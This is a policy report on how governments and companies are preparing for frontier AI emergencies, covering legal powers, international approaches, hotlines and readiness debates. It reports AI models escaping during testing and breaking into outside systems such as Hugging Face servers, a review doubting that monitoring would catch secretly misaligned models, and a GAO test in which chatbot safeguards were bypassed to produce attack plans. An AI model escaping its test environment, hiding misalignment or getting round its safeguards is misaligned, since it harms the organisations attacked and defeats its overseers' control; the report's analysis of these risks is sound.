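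Games are better for finding gaps in planning. Some of the players had been deputy secretaries or had carried out security policy for years. If players with that experience do not know whether the government can shut down a set of vulnerable machines, either no plan exists or the people who would need it have never seen it. Either problem is worth fixing, and a game can reveal it even if the scenario is unrealistic.

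RAND has suggested rerunning the same scenario after giving players a capability they lacked, such as quick attribution of the attack. Comparing the two sets of runs would show whether the capability changed players' decisions. This would be more useful than knowing that they asked for the capability, though it would not show that anyone could build it.

A drill provides stronger evidence than a game because people have to do the task instead of discussing it. An agency could ring its own emergency number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can decide. A developer could isolate a group of machines running a harmless model and record what else stops working. If the plan allows an hour and the drill takes nine, the delay is evidence of a problem whether or not the game was realistic.

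### A million programmers, from the first day to the first month

Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a forthcoming model equal to a million of the best human programmers. Such an announcement could come before anyone had stolen the model, misused it or lost control of it.

On the first day, officials need to find out whether the claim is true. The number of copies is easier to check than their quality, because running a million copies takes a lot of chips. A million copies writing 30 tokens a second each produce 30 million tokens a second. If one chip can produce 1,000 tokens a second, the company needs 30,000 chips, which draw about 42 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and the real rate depends heavily on the model, but the company's cloud supplier will know roughly how many chips the company has. To check the copies' quality,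 officials need specialists, a set of unpublished problems and the company's permission.

Meanwhile the company may already be using the model. A million copies working around the clock at human speed would do 24 million hours of work by Tuesday morning, as much as one person working 2,000 hours a year would do in 12,000 years. If the copies were improving the next model, a 30-day review before release would begin after they had done much of the important work. No official has a clear power to make an American company pause its own use of a model. Commerce could try another export letter, but it would apply only to the company's foreign staff.

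The model weights also need protection. They became one of the world's most attractive targets when the announcement went out, and no single agency is responsible for protecting them.

In the first week, officials may have enough test results to choose which banks, utilities and software makers should get the model early to look for flaws in their own systems. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but it cannot order a private water company to do so. The government also has to talk to Beijing, because China's leaders will have read the announcement and may wonder whether the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage. A prepared message could give details of the safeguards without exaggerating the model's military usefulness.

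In the first month, the Pentagon has to decide whether to use the model, the company wants to sell it, and any voluntary review is close to ending. Officials who imposed restrictions in the first week have to decide whether to lift them. Without an agreed test for doing so, they may keep the restrictions simply because nobody wants to be blamed for removing them.

The table marks what the public record shows about each decision. Classified plans may fill some of the gaps.

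| When | Decision | Who owns it | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Take charge of the response | None known | The president can appoint someone |
| Day | Test the claim | NSA for cyber ability, CAISI by agreement | None known if the company refuses |
| Day | Pause the company's own use | None known | None clear |
| Day | Protect the weights | None known, as several agencies share the task | Company's consent, unless the FBI suspects a crime |
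| Week | Choose who gets early access | Several officials under the White House framework | Voluntary agreement |
| Week | Order urgent patching | CISA for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for its own networks | None known that covers private companies generally |
| Week | Delay the release | Commerce Department | Disputed for foreign users, none clear for Americans |
| Week | Reassure other governments | President and State Department | The president's foreign-policy powers |
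| Month | Use the model in the armed forces | Pentagon | Ordinary buying powers, if the company will sell |
| Month | Set conditions for public release | None known | None clear |
| Month | Lift the restrictions | Whoever imposed them | Same law, but no published test |

The most serious gap is in pausing the company's own use of the model. No one is responsible for ordering the pause, no one clearly has the legal power to do so, and the decision comes up on the first day, when delay would do the most harm. Setting conditions for release has the same two problems, but officials would have a month to improvise, as they did with GPT-5.6.

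The president could fill the blanks in the third column this week by naming an official and a deputy for each decision. Filling the fourth column is harder and would mostly require Congress to act. Until then, the government could ask each frontier developer to sign an agreement that permits immediate testing and a pause of, say, 72 hours if a named official requests one. Companies have reason to accept a short, defined pause after seeing an undefined one in June. In return, they would probably want officials to promise not to use the test results against them in an unrelated dispute.

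## How Britain, the European Union, China and Canada are preparing

The US government can ask frontier developers for a 72-hour pause because most of them are American companies. Britain, Canada and most EU countries depend on models that foreign companies build under foreign law. They may be able to test those models or keep them off their own markets, but they can't easily stop a laboratory in California from using one internally.

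| | See frontier models | Compel a developer | Defend networks | Act against a foreign company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Often before release, if the company agrees | No dedicated AI law | Strong cyber agency, new cyber bill not yet law | Mostly by asking |
| European Union | Patchy access, but a legal right to it since August 2026 | Can demand information, access and changes | Mostly the job of 27 member states | Can fine the company or restrict the model's sale |
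| China | Domestic models, and foreign ones after release | Extensive powers over companies in China | Strict rules on reporting attacks | Can block the service in China |
| Canada | Mainly through partners | Proposed AI law lapsed in 2025 | National cyber centre | Mostly by asking |

### Britain's expertise and the Manchester Compact

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the best model testers outside the AI companies, but it relies on those companies' consent. On 29 November it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that this was highly uncertain. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records that Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day.

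Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A committee led by the prime minister can settle disputes between ministries, whereas the American arrangements often leave such disputes unresolved. But Burnham did not say in the announcement who would make decisions in an emergency if he was unavailable.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

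- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could become real duties if the compact added deadlines and named the inspectors. Burnham suggested the experts might work inside the companies. The guardrail on control is harder to turn into a rule, because no developer can yet prove that a very capable model will always do what people want. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

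Britain is asking other countries to accept checks that its own law doesn't require. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could impose a reporting duty on the British operations of at least one frontier developer without waiting for the G20. DeepMind's American parent company might respond by moving sensitive work abroad. That risk is a good argument for an international standard, but a weaker argument against a simple duty to report incidents.

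British plans for defending networks are more concrete. The latest budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would make essential services, data centres and IT suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the national cyber agency in November than in the previous six months combined, though victims may also have become better at recognising such attacks. He said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Yet the bill does not cover government services, and the government has promised only to review whether it should.

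If an American company's model escaped and attacked a British hospital, ministers would have few legal options. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime but generally requires proof that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and the developer's staff might not have known the model had accessed the hospital's systems. The hospital could sue, but a lawsuit would not stop the attack.

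### What the EU can order a developer to do

The European Union has the powers that Britain lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission's AI Office does the work. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that become steadily more intrusive:

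1. **Information (Article 91).** The office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If those aren't enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the source code.
3. **Measures (Article 93).** It can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

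The European Commission prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and regards its new powers as a backup. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. That could produce a quick remedy without years of litigation if the commitments are specific enough to check.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. The fine is less of a deterrent to a fast-growing company, because its current turnover is much higher than the previous year's. If a developer's turnover triples in a year, a 3 per cent fine equals only 1 per cent of its current turnover.

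The office is short of staff. In July its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, gives the Commission's own figure, which is slightly higher at just over 40. The office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, so it has little more than one specialist for each. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030, which is slow given how fast the technology is changing.

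Legal rights to access models may also conflict with American orders. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A company that refuses access now risks a fine. But if the US government again bars foreigners from using a model, as it did in June, the company could not comply with both the ban and the AI Office's request.

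The EU's powers also don't extend to national security. The AI Act excludes military, defence and national-security uses of AI, and each member state runs its own intelligence services and armed forces. The EU can help them prepare, and in July it published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that promised a blueprint for structured access to frontier models. But it can't order a national intelligence service to use that access or an army to rehearse for an emergency.

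### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

Incidents over the summer have given the EU the first enforcement test of its AI rules. During tests, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says the companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

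Formal proceedings could open this month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, but the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. In the roughly five months since the Hugging Face attack, the time horizon of the best models has grown about 2.6-fold on METR's trend, so an investigation into July's safeguards could easily end with orders suited to July's models rather than newer ones.

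The legal difficulty is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules, because the tests were internal and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers must assess and reduce a model's serious risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, the exemption can't excuse a company from managing the risks of a model it is preparing to sell. The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when models in testing reached RubyGems, a public library of software.

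The answer may depend on what each model did. The Next Web reported that the models behind the Hugging Face attack included Sol, the flagship OpenAI put on the market that summer. But in a report quoted in Andrš (2026), *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model it used only internally. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident, which it did, but that the Act may not cover future ones.

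Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, takes a middle position. Tests before a company starts using a model would be exempt, but the Act would apply once staff use the model for ordinary work, unless the company had developed and deployed it solely for scientific research. The Act would therefore cover an assistant that helps a company's lawyers. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that designs the next model, which may be the most dangerous internal use. The Act also covers a company's own use most clearly when that use takes place in the EU, and most frontier research happens elsewhere.

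Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The attack on a real company does not seem to qualify, because nobody at OpenAI intended the models to leave the laboratory.

The Commission therefore has a reasonable case over models the companies later sold in Europe, and a much weaker one over models they never meant to sell. Even if it wins, its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the European market, is poorly suited to these incidents because it has no effect on a model that was never offered there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved to another. Requiring safer testing, such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes a problem, would be more useful.

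Küsters suggests borrowing from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. This would separate finding out what happened from deciding whom to punish. It would also give the AI Office a clear way to hear about escapes. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained in July that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

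### What China's plans provide for

China's government can put more pressure on its AI developers than any Western government can put on theirs. Its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and regulators can order a public AI service to close. Officials could probably see an unreleased Chinese model if they wanted to, but they would need to know it existed and have specialists who could test it. Outsiders have little evidence of how often officials examine such models.

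Chinese planning documents mention AI emergencies but give few details about how to handle one. In February 2025, the Communist Party and the State Council revised the national emergency plan to include AI safety among the risks to prepare for, alongside others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan covers all disasters, so it doesn't specify who would isolate an escaped model. A national standards committee published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2025. This nonbinding guidance covers the technology in more detail, including loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons.

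Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure in China have had to report more serious cyber incidents within an hour, whereas Britain's cybersecurity bill would allow 24 hours. The shorter deadline alerts officials quickly but also produces reports from people who don't yet know what has happened.

China's rules have a gap similar to the EU's. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI requires safety assessments for services offered to the public that could influence public opinion, but exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, which officials can't recall no matter how much authority the government has over the company.

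Chinese lawyers have noticed the problem of unreleased models. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, advises Chinese companies to build safety into training and testing before the law requires it. It suggests monitoring a model's written reasoning, using two layers of network isolation and setting up a procedure for reporting security incidents, among other measures.

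Other Chinese analysts see American AI safety policy largely as a way to build state power. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) argues that the June executive order and NSPM-11 show Washington speeding up AI development while gaining more ability to see, coordinate and control it, rather than simply turning from deregulation to regulation. The analysts expect a tiered system in which trusted partners get the best models and other countries get less, so that AI spreads in blocs.

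Much of this agrees with what American critics say about de facto licensing. But a voluntary test that a critic in Washington considers too weak can look like mobilisation to someone in Shanghai. The university's analysts don't speak for the Chinese government, but if officials in Beijing share their view, the American measures could encourage China to bring its own developers closer to its armed forces.

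China is also recruiting partners. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping presented it as a natural leader of global AI governance, and 29 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Next Web found that its plans gave few specifics, so it isn't yet clear that members would get a Chinese model, a warning or help in an emergency.

### Canada's five scenarios

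In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office held a workshop with about 30 people. Participants considered how AI might look by 2030, depending on how fast it improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are near the frontier. CIGI combined these uncertainties into five scenarios.

| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
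|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Little better than today's, but easier to control | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Adopt AI and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced but short of AGI | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | A very fast war between their owners | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
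| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

The scenarios are useful because a development that reduces the danger in one can increase it in another. Reliable control over AI reduces the danger of a rogue system but makes the technology more useful to a would-be dictator. A government that planned only for loss of control might put every powerful model under one authority and so increase the risk of tyranny. CIGI therefore recommends checks on control of AI within companies, within countries and between countries.

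Its most ambitious recommendation is that no one should develop AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has judged the global risk tolerable. Developers would need authorisation before starting work on systems above certain capability thresholds, including internal models, which most existing rules handle badly. But no institution has the authority to make that judgment for the world, and Canada can't create one alone.

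On its own, Canada can address mainly the first two scenarios, by hardening networks and helping workers and businesses adapt. For the other three, CIGI advises countries outside the leading group to start building agreements that the AI powers could join later. Small countries have drafted useful rules in other fields, but a treaty without the United States and China would not restrain the developers that matter most.

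### Choices for countries with no frontier developer

Most countries are in Canada's position or a weaker one. They can get frontier AI most quickly through an access agreement with a developer. Their banks and hospitals could then search for flaws with the same kind of model that attackers may soon have. The weakness of these agreements became clear in June, when the American order cut off Anthropic's foreign users within hours. A contract can require a company to give notice before ending access, but the company's home government can still override the contract.

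Countries can share testing instead of each building a complete institute. Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing common methods, according to Christoph. Burnham has also offered other countries AISI's expertise. A smaller member could specialise in testing for risks its partners neglect, such as attacks on its own electricity grid or dangerous requests in its own language. But members would still need developers' consent to test their models.

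A country with its own computing centre can run open models that no foreign government can switch off. These models would be somewhat less capable than the leading ones. If the lag AISI measured on cyber tasks also applied to METR's software tasks, their time horizons would be about a quarter to a half as long. That is good enough for much defensive work, and far better than losing access to a stronger model during an attack.

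Training a competitive model is much harder. In 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, but CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. Most of the chips would also be American designs, so a domestic data centre would reduce dependence on foreign companies but not end it.

Several countries could pool their money in a joint project. Twelve European states founded the physics laboratory CERN in 1954, and it has since built machines that none of them could easily have afforded alone. An AI project would be harder to share because its product would have immediate military and commercial value. Members would have to agree in advance who could use the model, who could stop it and which intelligence service would guard the weights. If they could not agree, a thief would only need to breach the least secure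 partner. The project would be meant to make the AI race safer, but it would also add another competitor.

Patching networks and buying enough computing power to run open models look like the best first steps for a country with limited money. Both remain useful if an access agreement fails. Joining a frontier training project makes sense only for a group of rich countries prepared to spend heavily for many years.

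### Hotlines, warnings and limits between rivals

Access agreements and joint tests work best between countries that trust each other, but the most dangerous misunderstandings are likely to arise between countries that don't. Analysts at Fudan University point out that military AI has no mature crisis channels like those nuclear powers built, and that states know little about how much human oversight their rivals keep. The G20 is a promising place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.

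An incident hotline lets one government explain an alarming event before another reacts to it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967 President Johnson used it to tell the Soviets that American planes were flying to investigate an attack on the US ship Liberty, not to join the war between Israel and its neighbours. An AI hotline could carry a similar message, such as "an American company has lost control of this agent, and we did not order the attack".

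A hotline costs little to set up and reveals little. Its main weakness is that the other side may not answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government could also use the line to blame a deliberate attack on a rogue agent. Technical staff on both sides should therefore test the line regularly and agree what evidence to send with such a claim, such as logs and the addresses of affected machines.

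Governments could promise to tell each other about dangerous AI incidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Later that year, countries agreed on a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents likely to affect their neighbours. An escaped AI agent could cross a border much faster than radioactive dust, and a warning might let other countries block it.

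The case against sharing a warning is strongest when the recipient could use its details in an attack. This month Washington briefed Britain about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before Anthropic and OpenAI announced them. Giving Beijing the same details would be much harder to justify, because they might help China read American messages. A workable agreement could cover signs of an escaped agent, such as its network traffic, while leaving out new software flaws and the methods used to build the model. It would also depend on companies reporting quickly to their governments.

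In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, offered to bring the leading companies together to discuss it. An agreement among American companies would give them more time for safety work, but they would still worry about Chinese developers. A limit agreed by the American and Chinese governments would address that worry if each could check that the other was complying.

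In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the promise has no means of verification. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which also had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The Biden-Xi promise is still worth having as a statement of intent, but neither side could safely base its defences on it.

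Large training runs are easier to check than software because they need many chips and a lot of power. If inspectors visited one in ten declared data centres each month, chosen at random, a site that broke the rules for six months would have a 47 per cent chance of a visit in that time (1 − 0.9^6 = 0.47). Visiting one in four would raise the chance to 82 per cent. The inspectors would still have to recognise a violation, and they would never visit undeclared sites.

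Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit on computing, because developers would need fewer chips each year to reach the same level of capability. The countries would have to lower the limit regularly or add tests of what models can do. Such tests would be more intrusive, since they could reveal military abilities and commercial secrets.

CIGI raises the harsher possibility that rivals agree in advance on predictable levels of sabotage and retaliation. Such an agreement might stop an attack on a data centre from leading to a larger war, but it might also make the first act of sabotage seem normal, and it would not help much if a government attacked the wrong site. Hotlines and narrow accident warnings carry less risk and could start without inspectors. They would also let officials learn whether the other side answers calls at any hour and tells the truth about small incidents,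 before either country had to trust an agreement limiting its most valuable technology.

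## Judging whether governments and companies are ready

Patching, drills and hotlines all cost money, and someone who thinks AGI is decades away may ask why governments should hurry. The case that they are unprepared rests on four claims:

1. AI's abilities may rise faster than institutions can act.
2. Much of the knowledge that officials need is in private hands.
3. Companies have neither the means nor enough incentive to protect the public by themselves.
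4. Acting late costs more than acting early.

None of these depends on a date for AGI, but each could be wrong.

### Whether institutions are too slow

The events of 2026 mostly support the claim about speed. Governments were slow to build capacity, as their 2035 targets for replacing old cryptography showed. But officials could act quickly, as when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models before specialists had properly checked the evidence. Acting quickly is therefore a poor measure of readiness unless someone has prepared the tests and rules beforehand.

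People who have worked in these institutions also think the institutions are slow. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national-security specialists between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 per cent were current or former US government staff, including retired generals and former under secretaries, with a median of ten years' service. The survey had more than 70 questions, in which respondents ranked threats, identified gaps in the country's defences, forecast when AGI would arrive and estimated the chance of various disasters.

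Fifty-nine per cent of respondents named speed of response among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 48 per cent named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 per cent named coordination between government and business. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Their forecasts are harder to interpret. The median best guess for AGI was 2032. The median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, though the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Yet only 26 per cent of respondents put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 at 10 per cent or more. Many must either think that most losses of control would not lead to mass death or have counted minor cases, such as an agent that briefly ignores its instructions.

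The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) opens by claiming that a majority of the experts think the risk of catastrophe is at or above the level they would tolerate. Of the 111 respondents, 56 gave concrete answers about both the risk and their limit, and about 34 of those (61 per cent) held this view. Nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, and only 25 clearly put it higher.

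The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and they acknowledge that people already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part as a result. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so answers about control might be more pessimistic today. The answers about slow institutions deserve more weight than the forecasts, because respondents know their own agencies firsthand but have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

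### How much officials can learn from companies

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts. Almost 70 per cent expected frontier developers to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. One of the group's main worries was that companies would gain power over the officials meant to oversee them.

Companies share a lot when they choose to. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch, and Anthropic let METR study its internal research but did not let it publish most of the key evidence. The claim about private knowledge is therefore stronger for models that companies use only internally than for finished products.

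Access is also of limited use to a government that can't check what it sees. CAISI and the NSA both test models, so some of the officials surveyed were exaggerating when they complained that the government had no independent capacity to evaluate AI. But neither organization has published enough for outsiders to know how much it could do in a crisis.

### Whether companies can protect the public

Two outside reviews published this autumn are relevant to the claim about companies. One is about what models might do against their operators' wishes, and the other about what users can get models to do.

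Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company thought its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic considered it unlikely that the models had strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they had severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment. It thought its safeguards would probably contain a model with known faults, or with faults that appeared only in certain situations. But it considered the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model was secretly and pervasively misaligned.

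Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

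This is a temporary kind of safety. A company that relies on its models' limitations needs other protection in place before those limitations disappear.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the review point by point. It had already acknowledged some of the weaknesses in its report, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the company announced five days before the review came out that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over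 the publication of their risk analysis.

Deeper access has not settled every disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe by automating AI research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is much less useful if a company and its evaluators can't agree whether it has been crossed.

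In the spring, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covertly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could be misused. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), which became public in November, describes the results. Each chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the testers got past them with common techniques. Within 12 hours, each chatbot had produced a violent attack plan that GAO judged workable, based on research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

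Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, warned that bad actors could misuse AI, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Officials from the four companies generally told GAO that they would keep improving the safety of their products, which is a reasonable promise but does not rebut the criticism. Their better defence is that GAO tested each chatbot on one scenario, using models that are now at least six months old, and that its main results include no comparison with people working without AI. The results are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but weak evidence of how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could find elsewhere.

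Companies have some incentive to be careful. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. But by then their models had already broken into other organisations' systems. Cotra also points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies therefore lack some of the scientific knowledge they need, and neither a stricter law nor a bigger budget could supply it immediately.

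### When late action costs more

Mark Beall, who used to work on AI at the Pentagon, told policymakers that "every month of delay reduces your future choices" (Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*). This is true of some measures but not all. Suppose acting early costs c, acting late costs k times as much, and the probability that action will prove necessary is p. Waiting has an expected cost of pkc, so acting early is cheaper only if

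p > 1/k

If acting late costs four times as much as acting early, early action is worthwhile only when the need is more than 25 per cent likely. Shielded data centres and security clearances may be impossible to complete in time if started late, so even a small chance of needing them could justify starting early. Detailed rules about a technology could cost less to write late, because rules written early may need replacing. The claim about delay therefore supports starting slow construction and vetting now, but not necessarily writing every rule.

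### The case against treating AGI as an emergency

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because a new ability has little effect until someone turns it into a product, organisations buy it and people change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Hospitals and power companies are likely to be especially slow to adopt AI, since their mistakes can kill people. On this view, AI does not suddenly become more dangerous when its test scores jump, and institutions have time to adjust.

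Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many of the best defences lie outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so email filters and bank checks may protect people better than a model's refusals. These defences also work against criminals who use an open model. They therefore favour resilience, meaning many overlapping protections and a quick recovery when one fails. Restricting AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies' security and good behaviour. GAO's results fit this view, because if patient users can get past every chatbot's safeguards, physical security at the targets matters more.

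Others doubt that AGI is a useful planning target. One respondent in the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy." Other respondents suspected companies of bending the definitions to attract investment. A water company should take an old control panel off the open internet before it prepares for a superhuman attacker.

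Alarm can also do damage. If officials believe that a decisive technology is months away, they may hide what they know, monitor more people and cut corners to stay ahead of rivals. Beall urged the government to prepare for nationalising AI development, end research partnerships with a leading Chinese university and make cloud companies verify their customers. Customer checks could catch a foreign military, but would also create records of what many innocent customers do. Alarm doesn't always lead people to favour a race, though, as Beall also condemned talk of bombing data centres and called for a treaty with China.

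### Which objections survived 2026

The year's events weakened the idea that slow adoption gives everyone time to prepare. Criminals can adopt AI without procurement approval, and AI-assisted attacks rose within months of the June warnings. A model that can act on the internet during a test may also cause harm before anyone has adopted it, and the model with the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face had no customers.

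AI adoption is still slow in most legitimate work. The Pentagon, for example, spent 18 months vetting Anthropic. This slowness delays some of the economic upheaval people expect from AGI, but it also means defenders are slower to start using AI.

The case for resilience remained strong through the year. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency had seen. But organisations now have to put these defences in place much faster than they usually do.

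The doubts about AGI as a target also stand, since plans tied to particular abilities would have covered every emergency of 2026.

The worry about secrecy looks better founded than it did a year ago, now that the White House has withheld its testing framework and officials have paused CAISI's public reports. The Pentagon's preference for speed over caution is also some evidence of a race. There is much less evidence that fear of AGI has caused new surveillance. Much of the secrecy arose because officials were building a system in a hurry without a statute, which is a reason to agree on public rules before the next emergency.

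### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress on tests. In 2021 professional forecasters commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that the best model would score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best model scored 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

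Extrapolating from trends has produced better forecasts than intuition, but these forecasts have also been too low. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR reported up to 27 hours, though on a different set of tasks.

Forecasts have often predicted that AI would be adopted sooner than it was. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Nine years later, hospitals were still hiring radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none that year.

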